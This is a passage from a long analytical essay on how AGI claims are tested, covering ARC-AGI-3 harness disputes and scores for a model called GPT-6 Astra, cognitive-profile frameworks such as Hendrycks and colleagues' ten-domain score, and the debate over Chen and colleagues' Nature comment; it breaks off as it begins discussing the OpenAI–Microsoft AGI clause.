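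This is a strong objection to a harness built for the benchmark, but retained reasoning and compaction contain no hints about the games. In a response reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers makes comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

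The fair score therefore depends on the question. The 99.9% score is the one to use for judging whether Astra, as customers use it, can learn new games as efficiently as people, while 62.7% is the one to use for comparing Astra with a rival's model. Even a shared harness, though, may suit one developer's training better than another's.

Comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses is a mistake. News reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The claim that Sol beat Claude Opus 5 has a similar flaw, because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.16% on the harder private ones.

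Claims from other companies need the same care. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims it scored 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. The score was presumably on the public games, since outsiders can't normally run the private ones. ARC Prize never includes public-game scores on its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a harness that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

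### Figures that changed around the launch

According to Constantin, OpenAI revised five of its published figures between Astra's launch and 6 September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives an example from OpenAI's page, where Astra's rate of invented facts changed from 4.2% to 2.0%, then back to 4.2%. ARC Prize also made a revision, changing its scoring in April.

Live Science also cites a Fortune report that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.9%. These scores match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI probably switched to the better of two genuine runs. The difference is small, but with a pass mark of 99%, Astra would have passed at high effort and failed at maximum effort. Testers should therefore name the effort setting in advance, so that developers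 can't choose the best of several results.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he also stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, often at superhuman speed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, then wrote that "AGI has arrived", and Marcus replied with his own checklist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

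On 10 September the AGI Society, which publishes a journal on the subject, compared the claims with the public evidence. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. They also gave no comparator, so nobody can say what result would have shown them to be wrong.

The AGI Society then reviewed tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and found that many had not been run on Astra. For the Lovelace test, which a system passes by creating something its designers can't explain from its design, the Society could cite only earlier GPT models. These missing results leave the case that Astra is AGI incomplete, though they aren't evidence against it.

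The review also covers a mathematical result that many people associated with Astra. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A different and more capable internal model had produced the proof. Astra converted it into a form that a computer can check and verified it, which doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof. A claim that a particular system is AGI has to rest on what that system can do, as the single-system rule on Metaculus requires.

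### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. In OpenAI's launch post, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called it the best model he and his colleagues had tested. But in ARC Prize's article he said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and noted that the foundation had said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The reason, according to Live Science, is that the games are closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect, unlike the open-ended situations of real life.

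In the spring, ARC Prize presented its human results as proof that AGI had not arrived, and in September it denied that matching those results meant AGI had arrived. The two positions are consistent, though they may look convenient. A system that can learn anything people can should be able to learn simple games, so failing them is evidence against general competence. Passing them is weaker evidence for it, because a system might learn the games and still be unable to learn bookkeeping.

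Suppose a general system would fail the test only 2% of the time, and a system without general competence would fail it 70% of the time. The system without general competence is 35 times as likely to fail, while the general one is only about three times as likely to pass. Someone who gave a system a 20% chance of being general before the test should lower that to under 1% if it fails and raise it to 45% if it passes.

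The difference shrinks if something else can cause a failure. If there is also a 30% chance that the harness makes a system fail whatever its ability, a failure should lower the estimate from 20% to only 9%, while a pass should still raise it to 45%. Sceptics who relied on low scores therefore needed to show that the harness was not to blame, and OpenAI's experiment with Sol suggests that it partly was. The argument also depends on people nearly always passing. Testers finished only 42% of attempts on the public games, so failing one game is not unusual for a human. A score below 1% across 55 games was much stronger evidence than a single failure, even though the private games are harder.

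There is also direct evidence that a system can do well on ARC-AGI-3 without being general. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%. That is higher than Astra's result on the Standard harness, though on a different set of private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built. Tufa Labs also won a preview contest in 2025, scoring 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which moves would change the picture. No leading language model came close to that score when the benchmark was released the following March.

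Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures a specific part of AGI, and doubted that there would ever be a single test for the whole. He was also confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A list of such tasks would be better evidence than his prediction, as long as the testers also recorded how often eight-year-olds fail them.

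### Artificial games and leakage

The record of the ARC series partly supports Hawkins's complaint that machines master artificial tasks and still can't do a job. The first version, from 2019, took about five years to beat, and the second took little more than one. The third took six months, based on results with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize is already working on a fourth, which will focus on inventing new ideas, and hopes to release it in early 2027.

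Astra's other results also support him, because its large improvement on the games was not matched on other tests. On the Standard harness, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, which combines several benchmarks, and Astra did worse than Sol on that company's version of GDPval.

The reply is that new games limit leakage from training data in a way that realistic office tasks can't easily match. Millions of invoices, contracts and quotes are available to train on, so a system that handles them well may be reproducing what it has seen. An unfamiliar game has no stored answer to retrieve, so a system that plays it efficiently must have learned something during the test.

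But a new game protects the test only if the format is also unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes that developers achieved high scores on the older puzzles, deliberately or not, by training models on huge numbers of similar ones. A model can generate such puzzles itself, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successful attempts. During one test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the same number-to-colour mapping as the ARC puzzles, though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The model had evidently learned a lot about this type of puzzle, even though the test puzzles themselves were secret.

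The same may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize tries to discount such preparation, but it can inspect only the harness, not a developer's training data.

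A tester could combine the strengths of the two approaches by making the work realistic and the rules new. For instance, they could invent a stock-control program with its own commands and conventions, and ask office workers and AI systems to run a small warehouse with it for a day. They would count mistakes as well as moves, and use each program only once. A good result would show that a system can learn an unfamiliar tool quickly enough to do a job with it, which neither a puzzle game nor a standard office task can show.

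## Scoring a system against the range of human mental abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns short games, which is only one of many human mental abilities. Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring the others, and some AI researchers now propose using their tests. These researchers divide general competence into components such as memory and reasoning, test a system on each, and compare its results with people's.

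### Ten domains and a score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One version, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical ones and use ten domains worth 10 points each:

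| Domain | Examples of what it tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a hidden rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list of words, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
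| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally, spotting an impossible event | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

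GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage because it did not retain what it learned during use. Developers can partly make up for this by giving a model a long record of earlier exchanges to read. Hendrycks and colleagues call this workaround a "capability contortion" and argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

These scores are now old. On 19 August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published scores for a model released in 2026. Some recent progress could not raise the total. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, but GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics.

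The definition describes tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, so a developer can't pass by training on one public test. The drawback, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept, is that two graders may give the same system different totals, and no certifier decides between them.

The pass mark is 100%, which is meant to represent a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would lose points on calculus, musical judgement or art history. A system could also fall short because it moves a mouse pointer too slowly, since the speed category includes one point for that. If the standard is a "well-educated adult", the threshold should be the score that such adults get.

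With a lower pass mark, such as 95%, a model could pass while getting barely half the points for memory storage, the gap that Khoja and Hiscott (2025) consider hardest to close in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. In the same article, Khoja, who helped write the definition, forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

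### Averages that hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth, for an average of 90%. If the missing ability is memory storage, they write, the system would have a form of amnesia that severely limits it, so they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

A geometric mean treats the gap differently. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts both kinds of average into one formula:

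M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the domain scores, and p sets how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises weak domains even more. Fourati proposes scoring a system by the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table.

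| Way of combining the domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's score (average over p) | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because the model scored zero on memory storage. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. Using a thousandth would give 31%, and a billionth would give 8%. His overall score is less sensitive to this choice, and would be about 22% if zeros stayed at zero.

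Fourati also argues that his score agrees better with difficult benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Those results are closer to his 24% for GPT-5 than to the ordinary average of 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. A benchmark with easier puzzles would have agreed better with the ordinary average.

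Scoring rules that penalize weak domains are also very sensitive to small differences near zero. If a grader gave GPT-5 1% instead of 0% for memory storage, its geometric mean would rise from zero to 39%, while its ordinary average would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

The result also depends on how the tester divides up the abilities. The version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model with 16 broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on the combined domain, and its geometric mean over nine domains would have been 54%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* sorted the ten domains into two groups, and its results were most affected by where it placed the two long-term memory domains. Dividing abilities more finely can lower the score. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's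 70% for on-the-spot reasoning drops to 19% under a geometric mean of its parts, weighted by their points, because the model scored zero on one of them.

No formula of this kind distinguishes the gaps that matter from those that don't. A blind professor with full marks in everything except visual processing would have an ordinary average of 90% and a geometric mean of zero, and so would a person with severe amnesia and full marks in everything except memory. The professor is plainly a general intelligence and can do her job, while the person with amnesia could not hold most jobs. A better rule would set a minimum score for each domain, based on what people need for the work that the AGI claim covers.

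### Which people set the percentiles

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate a system on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as planning and checking one's own work. A system is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* says the paper's 2025 update rated the best systems as "emerging", the level below competent, but that rating predates GPT-6 Astra.

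The word "skilled" makes these thresholds much stricter than they sound. A system is compared with tax preparers when it prepares a tax return and with doctors when it makes a diagnosis. Todd defends this by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not random members of the public. But because the comparison group changes from task to task, a competent AGI, like a system that passes Nilsson's employment test, would be able to do more than any one person.

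DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), suggests a broader comparison group of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the US), sampled to be demographically representative. The people and the system would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The tasks would be private, and an independent third party would audit them and the results.

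Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, the tester calculates the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, which avoids the problem of combining them into an overall score.

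The proposal describes three kinds of profile but sets no pass mark for AGI. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on everything tested. A typical person would not beat the median on all ten faculties. About one person in eleven would if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, and one in 1,024 would if the faculties were unrelated.

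The 99th percentile is also hard to locate. In a random sample of 100 people, there is a 37% chance that nobody reaches the 99th percentile of the population. Percentiles are misleading on very easy tasks too. When nearly everyone gets full marks, one mistake can move a system from the middle of the human range to the bottom.

So far the framework is only a plan. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They criticise earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and for not including robust comparisons with people.

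The two frameworks could also disagree about the same product, such as an assistant that saves notes after each conversation and reads them the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the notes would count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues might treat them as a workaround. A tester could avoid this dispute by checking whether the assistant still remembers a client's preferences after three months and 500 other conversations. If the notes are a poor substitute for memory, the assistant should fail this test.

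### Do human tests work on machines?

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities are correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.6, someone at the 90th percentile on the first can be expected to score at about the 78th on the second. Employers can therefore learn something about an applicant's likely job performance from an hour of puzzles.

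A machine need not follow this pattern. A person who can repeat a long string of digits probably has a good working memory and is likely to reason well too, but a tape recorder can repeat a million digits and can't reason at all. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but retained nothing from one day to the next, a profile unlike almost any person's.

The same test can also measure different things in people and machines. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, people complete patterns of shapes. Psychologists use it to measure reasoning because nearly everyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as text descriptions. The models' low scores on the picture version therefore largely resulted from poor vision, and a tester who interpreted them the way they would a person's scores would have underestimated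 the models' reasoning.

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI systems by treating models like people taking tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Its main analysis used five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and only 19 models had scores on all five. For those models, one general factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people.

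This apparently closer link between abilities in machines may partly reflect the range of models in the sample, which runs from Llama 2, released in 2023, to much stronger models. Newer models are better at nearly everything. The models also learned from much of the same text, and their developers work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor's share fell to 77%. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the share at 66%, and they interpreted the factor as a sign of achievement rather than intelligence.

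Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. The last figure rests on four models, which he acknowledges are too few to confirm a change. They are also too few to show any general factor, because four models with unrelated scores would give a figure of about 60% on average.

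He also finds that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as evidence of underlying specialised abilities. However, removing a factor that affects five tests about equally pushes the average to around −0.25 whatever the tests measure. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. For example, the hardest mathematics and science tests are still positively correlated, as are simple arithmetic and programming.

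Even a strong general factor among models would not justify interpreting their scores the way we interpret people's. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 in memory storage. The correlation is perfect, and the model that is best at mathematics also has the best memory, but even its memory is far below human level. Krakauer's benchmarks also don't cover long-term memory storage or hearing, so we can't tell from his results whether success in mathematics predicts success in either.

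### What a profile can still show

Supporters of these tests can reply that a full profile depends much less on correlations than a short intelligence test does. A tester who wants to know whether a system remembers what happened yesterday can ask it. A failure is informative whether or not memory predicts anything else, because nearly every job involves remembering yesterday's instructions. The strength of Hendrycks and colleagues' approach is that it gives more than a total of 57%, which is not very informative on its own. Its zero for memory storage identifies a specific weakness that an employer would have to work around.

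*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists fixed the list of human abilities before anyone applied it to AI, so a developer can't quietly drop the domains in which its system is weak. The choice of tests, weights and certifier is still open to influence, and whoever makes these choices should disclose them. The paper also notes that breadth in such a profile means covering many domains, and doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions.

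The profile can also guide research. Khoja and Hiscott used it to separate gaps they thought ordinary engineering would close, such as hearing, from continual learning, which they thought needed a breakthrough. But the Raven's example shows that a tester should try a task in several formats before concluding which ability is missing.

High marks are harder to interpret than low ones. A system with full marks in all ten domains might still be unable to run a warehouse for a month, because the job requires using those abilities together throughout that time. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system on the actual work before deploying it, and say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice.

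Testers could investigate whether mental profiles predict job performance by measuring the profiles of a set of systems and running the same systems through job trials. With about 30 systems, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between, say, memory storage and success on projects that last several weeks. The systems would need to come from many developers, since 30 versions of two or three models would give much less information. If the profiles predicted which systems failed at which jobs, a good profile would be evidence about work that nobody has yet tested.

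## Accumulated evidence without a single pass mark: the argument in Nature

A profile of mental abilities can show where a system is weak, but researchers disagree about how to use one to decide whether the system is AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at UC San Diego, think this decision needs no formula or pass mark. In their Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they conclude that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin and David Danks work on data science, and Leon Bergen is a linguist. Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test study.

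### What the comment claims

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They require both breadth (abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each area). They use examples instead of numbers to indicate how much of each is enough. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they treat humans as clear cases of general intelligence and say that a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates.

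They also list four things that general intelligence does not require: perfection, since even specialists have gaps in their own fields; universality, since nobody can do every cognitive task; thinking the way humans do; and surpassing humans. In an article for the University of California, Johnson quotes Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". The condition matters because the Nature comment assumes that humans have general intelligence and sets aside the view that nobody does.

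The evidence comes in three tiers:

| Tier | What Chen and colleagues place in it | Do they say current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, and few humans meet it either |

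OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, announced seven months later, might belong in the third tier, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Most people considered generally intelligent have no olympiad medal or PhD, so the second tier is already a higher standard than people apply to one another.

The expert tier mixes evidence that anyone can check, such as an olympiad score, with evidence that is a matter of judgement, such as "competent practical reasoning". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that matching people in one field under well-defined conditions shows only specialised competence. They think the new development is the range of settings in which a single model now performs plausibly. Practical reasoning in unfamiliar settings would therefore be better evidence of generality than another olympiad medal.

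### From judging people to judging machines

The argument has three premises:

1. People credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. Language models now supply at least as much evidence of this kind.
3. Evidence that supports a conclusion about a person supports the same conclusion about a machine.

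The demand to judge machines and people by the same standard is reasonable. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that a rival standard, which defines intelligence as doing more with less, rules out almost all intelligent human action. A critic who applies such a standard only to machines is holding them to a test that people would fail.

The argument depends most on its third premise. A language model learns from far more text than any person could read, including textbooks and past exam papers, so a correct answer from a model may not mean the same thing as one from a student. In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is not enough if the shopper knows that someone has been making convincing imitations.

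Solving a set of problems can be much weaker evidence of general intelligence if the system has trained on similar ones. Suppose someone gives a system a 20% chance of being generally intelligent, and a generally intelligent system would solve the problems 95% of the time. If a system without general intelligence would solve them only 1% of the time, success raises the estimate to 96%. If training on similar problems lets such a system solve them 40% of the time, success raises the estimate to only 37%.

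Background knowledge also explains why people readily credit one another with general intelligence. Someone who meets a new colleague already knows that nearly all adults have it, so they need little further evidence from a short conversation. But they would discount the colleague's exam result if they learned that she had seen the questions beforehand, so it is consistent to discount a model's result for the same reason.

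Chen and colleagues can reply that models also solve problems they have not seen. Vannacci's reconstruction of their evidence in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* includes new mathematical problems and the transfer of skills between distant fields. GPT-6 Astra later solved most of First Proof's unpublished problems, which strengthens this reply. The third premise is much safer for tests that use unseen problems than for exams whose questions resemble the training data.

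### Block's objection

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that the ability to hold a conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, because something other than intelligence might produce the words. The usual illustration is a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks it up. The machine would pass any typed test of fixed length, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

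Nobody could build the table. With 30 characters to choose from, there are more than 10^738 ways to type a 500-character message, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large but says that this misses the conceptual point that good output doesn't have to come from intelligence. He is right that the example refutes a definition of intelligence purely in terms of output. But it barely weakens output as evidence, because a tester never has to worry that a real system contains the table.

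A more realistic worry is that a system could succeed through a mixture of memory and narrow technique. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, describes how this could happen with the early ARC puzzles. People could label a huge number of generated patterns with the rule each one shows, and a model trained on those labels could then reproduce their judgments. The puzzles would seem to test the model's reasoning, even though people had done most of the reasoning.

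Roitblat calls it a fallacy to infer general intelligence from success. He is right that the inference isn't deductively valid, but Chen and colleagues only need their conclusion to be probable. A doctor can't deduce an infection from a fever, but a fever is evidence of one, and becomes stronger evidence once tests rule out other causes. Ruling out other explanations for a language model's success means choosing problems it probably couldn't solve with memory and narrow technique alone.

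Maudlin goes further, saying language models prove that an unintelligent system of practical size can give mostly good answers. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Another reader asked him whether a machine very unlike a person could ever perform well enough to persuade him, and he said output alone could not. So none of the tests in the comment could change his mind without evidence about how the system works.

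Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. Chen and colleagues do describe intelligence as a functional property that systems made of different materials can have. But a functionalist can still deny that the look-up machine is intelligent, because the relevant roles include internal ones, such as using one belief to arrive at another. Functionalism supports the view that a machine could be intelligent, but it doesn't imply that the right output is enough.

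### Whether a known mechanism rules intelligence out

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in Nature in April, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that the comment treats people and language models as two black boxes to be judged by their output. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces intelligent behaviour, so he thinks it reasonable to explain that behaviour by intelligence. He argues that statistical training to predict the next token is already a sufficient explanation for what language models do, so showing that a model is intelligent would require evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

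People might fail this condition one day. If neuroscientists eventually explained all human behaviour in terms of brain cells, nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Explaining how a system's parts work can be compatible with calling the whole system intelligent. The training method also explains less than Vannacci suggests, because nobody can tell from it which problems a model will be able to solve. Leon Bergen admits in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful".

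Feser (2026) takes a harder line in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He compares AI to stage magic, which everyone knows is simulated, however good the trick, because of the methods magicians use. He argues that computers process the physical form of symbols and have no access to their meaning. Again, this assumes that no amount of such processing can amount to understanding, which is the point in dispute.

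His criticism of the definition is stronger. If "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence, defining intelligence by them is circular. He adds that a definition broad enough to fit both real and simulated intelligence can't distinguish them, just as "a yellowish metal" fits pyrite as well as gold. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. But he also holds that computers can only simulate this capacity, so his definition gives testers nothing to measure.

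### Different tests, different abilities

A series of tests can establish general intelligence only if each one measures what its users think it measures. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025), since revised to answer the *Nature* comment, argues that the comment's tiers don't meet this condition because they combine results that reflect different properties. It adds that any score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. A model may therefore fail only because it was never exposed to the subject.

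Krakauer's figures partly support this objection. Scores on eight benchmarks were all positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.42 to 0.96, but the correlation between a programming test and a harder test of general knowledge was only 0.04. Even strong correlations don't show that one underlying ability causes them. Krakauer notes that psychologists have long disagreed about whether the general factor in human test scores is a real capacity or only a statistical summary.

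However, Chen and colleagues don't need a single property. Their definition requires breadth and depth. Similarly, a decathlon can measure all-round athletic ability even though running and throwing are different skills. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities and answers the comment's question with yes in one sense and no in another.

But the comment has no equivalent of a decathlon's points table, so it's unclear how far strength in mathematics can make up for a missing ability, such as storing long-term memories, which GPT-5 fails to do. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI because they weigh that gap differently.

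### Which weaknesses to excuse

Chen and colleagues spend much of the comment answering objections based on what language models lack. One objection is that models invent facts, and they point out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. A reader on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can usually say which topics she knows little about, while a model's errors are unpredictable.

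*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in Nature, cites an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. The experiment dates from 2025, so newer models may do better, but it shows why a count of correct answers can miss a difference in judgement.

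Critics also object that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. But Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, so by his definition the faster learner is more intelligent even though the two play equally well. The reply therefore persuades only readers who already reject his definition.

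On autonomy, the comment compares a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, another Daily Nous reader, objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. An oracle could answer any question about a company's accounts without ever noticing that a supplier had stopped sending invoices. Whether it lacks intelligence or only initiative depends on how intelligence is defined, but either way the company would need someone else to spot the problem.

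Chen and colleagues argue that a system can be intelligent without a body, pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, sees a tension with their starting definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, excluding them narrows the definition in the models' favour.

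### What would count as failure

Chen and colleagues hold that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" and that people can recognise clear cases without one. This is fair for many vague concepts. We can recognise that some men are bald without knowing how many hairs separate baldness from thinning hair. But the replies in Nature show that current language models are a disputed case, which is where a threshold would help.

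The four things that the comment doesn't require make failure even harder to identify. Inventing a court case can be excused as imperfection, and failing to learn a new game as a lack of universality. Mistakes that no person would make can be attributed to a different kind of mind, and a lack of discoveries to the model not being superintelligent. Each excuse is reasonable, and some apply to people too, but together they could cover almost any failure above the first tier.

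A tester could reduce this problem by trying the same standard on older systems. Krakauer notes that Bubeck and colleagues had already claimed that GPT-4, which did poorly on the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, had a form of general intelligence. Judges could write down which failures would make them withhold the label, then examine anonymised records from GPT-4, newer models and ordinary adults. If they accepted the newer models but not GPT-4, they would have to say which improvement made the difference. If they accepted all three, critics could ask whether the standard was too lenient.

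### A verdict on the concept, not on the work

Chen and colleagues ask whether the concept of general intelligence applies to language models. They reject perfect reliability as a requirement and, according to Johnson, regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence rather than part of it. This is sensible for their question, since an accountant who makes careless mistakes is still generally intelligent.

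A competence-based test measures whether an employer can rely on the system. Claude Fable 5 failed most of its attempts at the office tasks in HANDBOOK.md. That result is compatible with the comment's conclusion, but few companies would let such a system work unsupervised. Payroll software, by contrast, is very reliable but has no general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject this separation. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, so reliability is part of the concept and strong test results can't replace it. On that reading, the comment's evidence is not enough. Their economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast that also depends on costs and how quickly businesses adopt the technology.

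## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When four academics conclude that current models are AGI, nobody's contract changes. For almost seven years, though, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its early investors, attached legal and financial consequences to the same verdict. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and in the original version that licence did not cover AGI. The threshold and the certifier changed over time:

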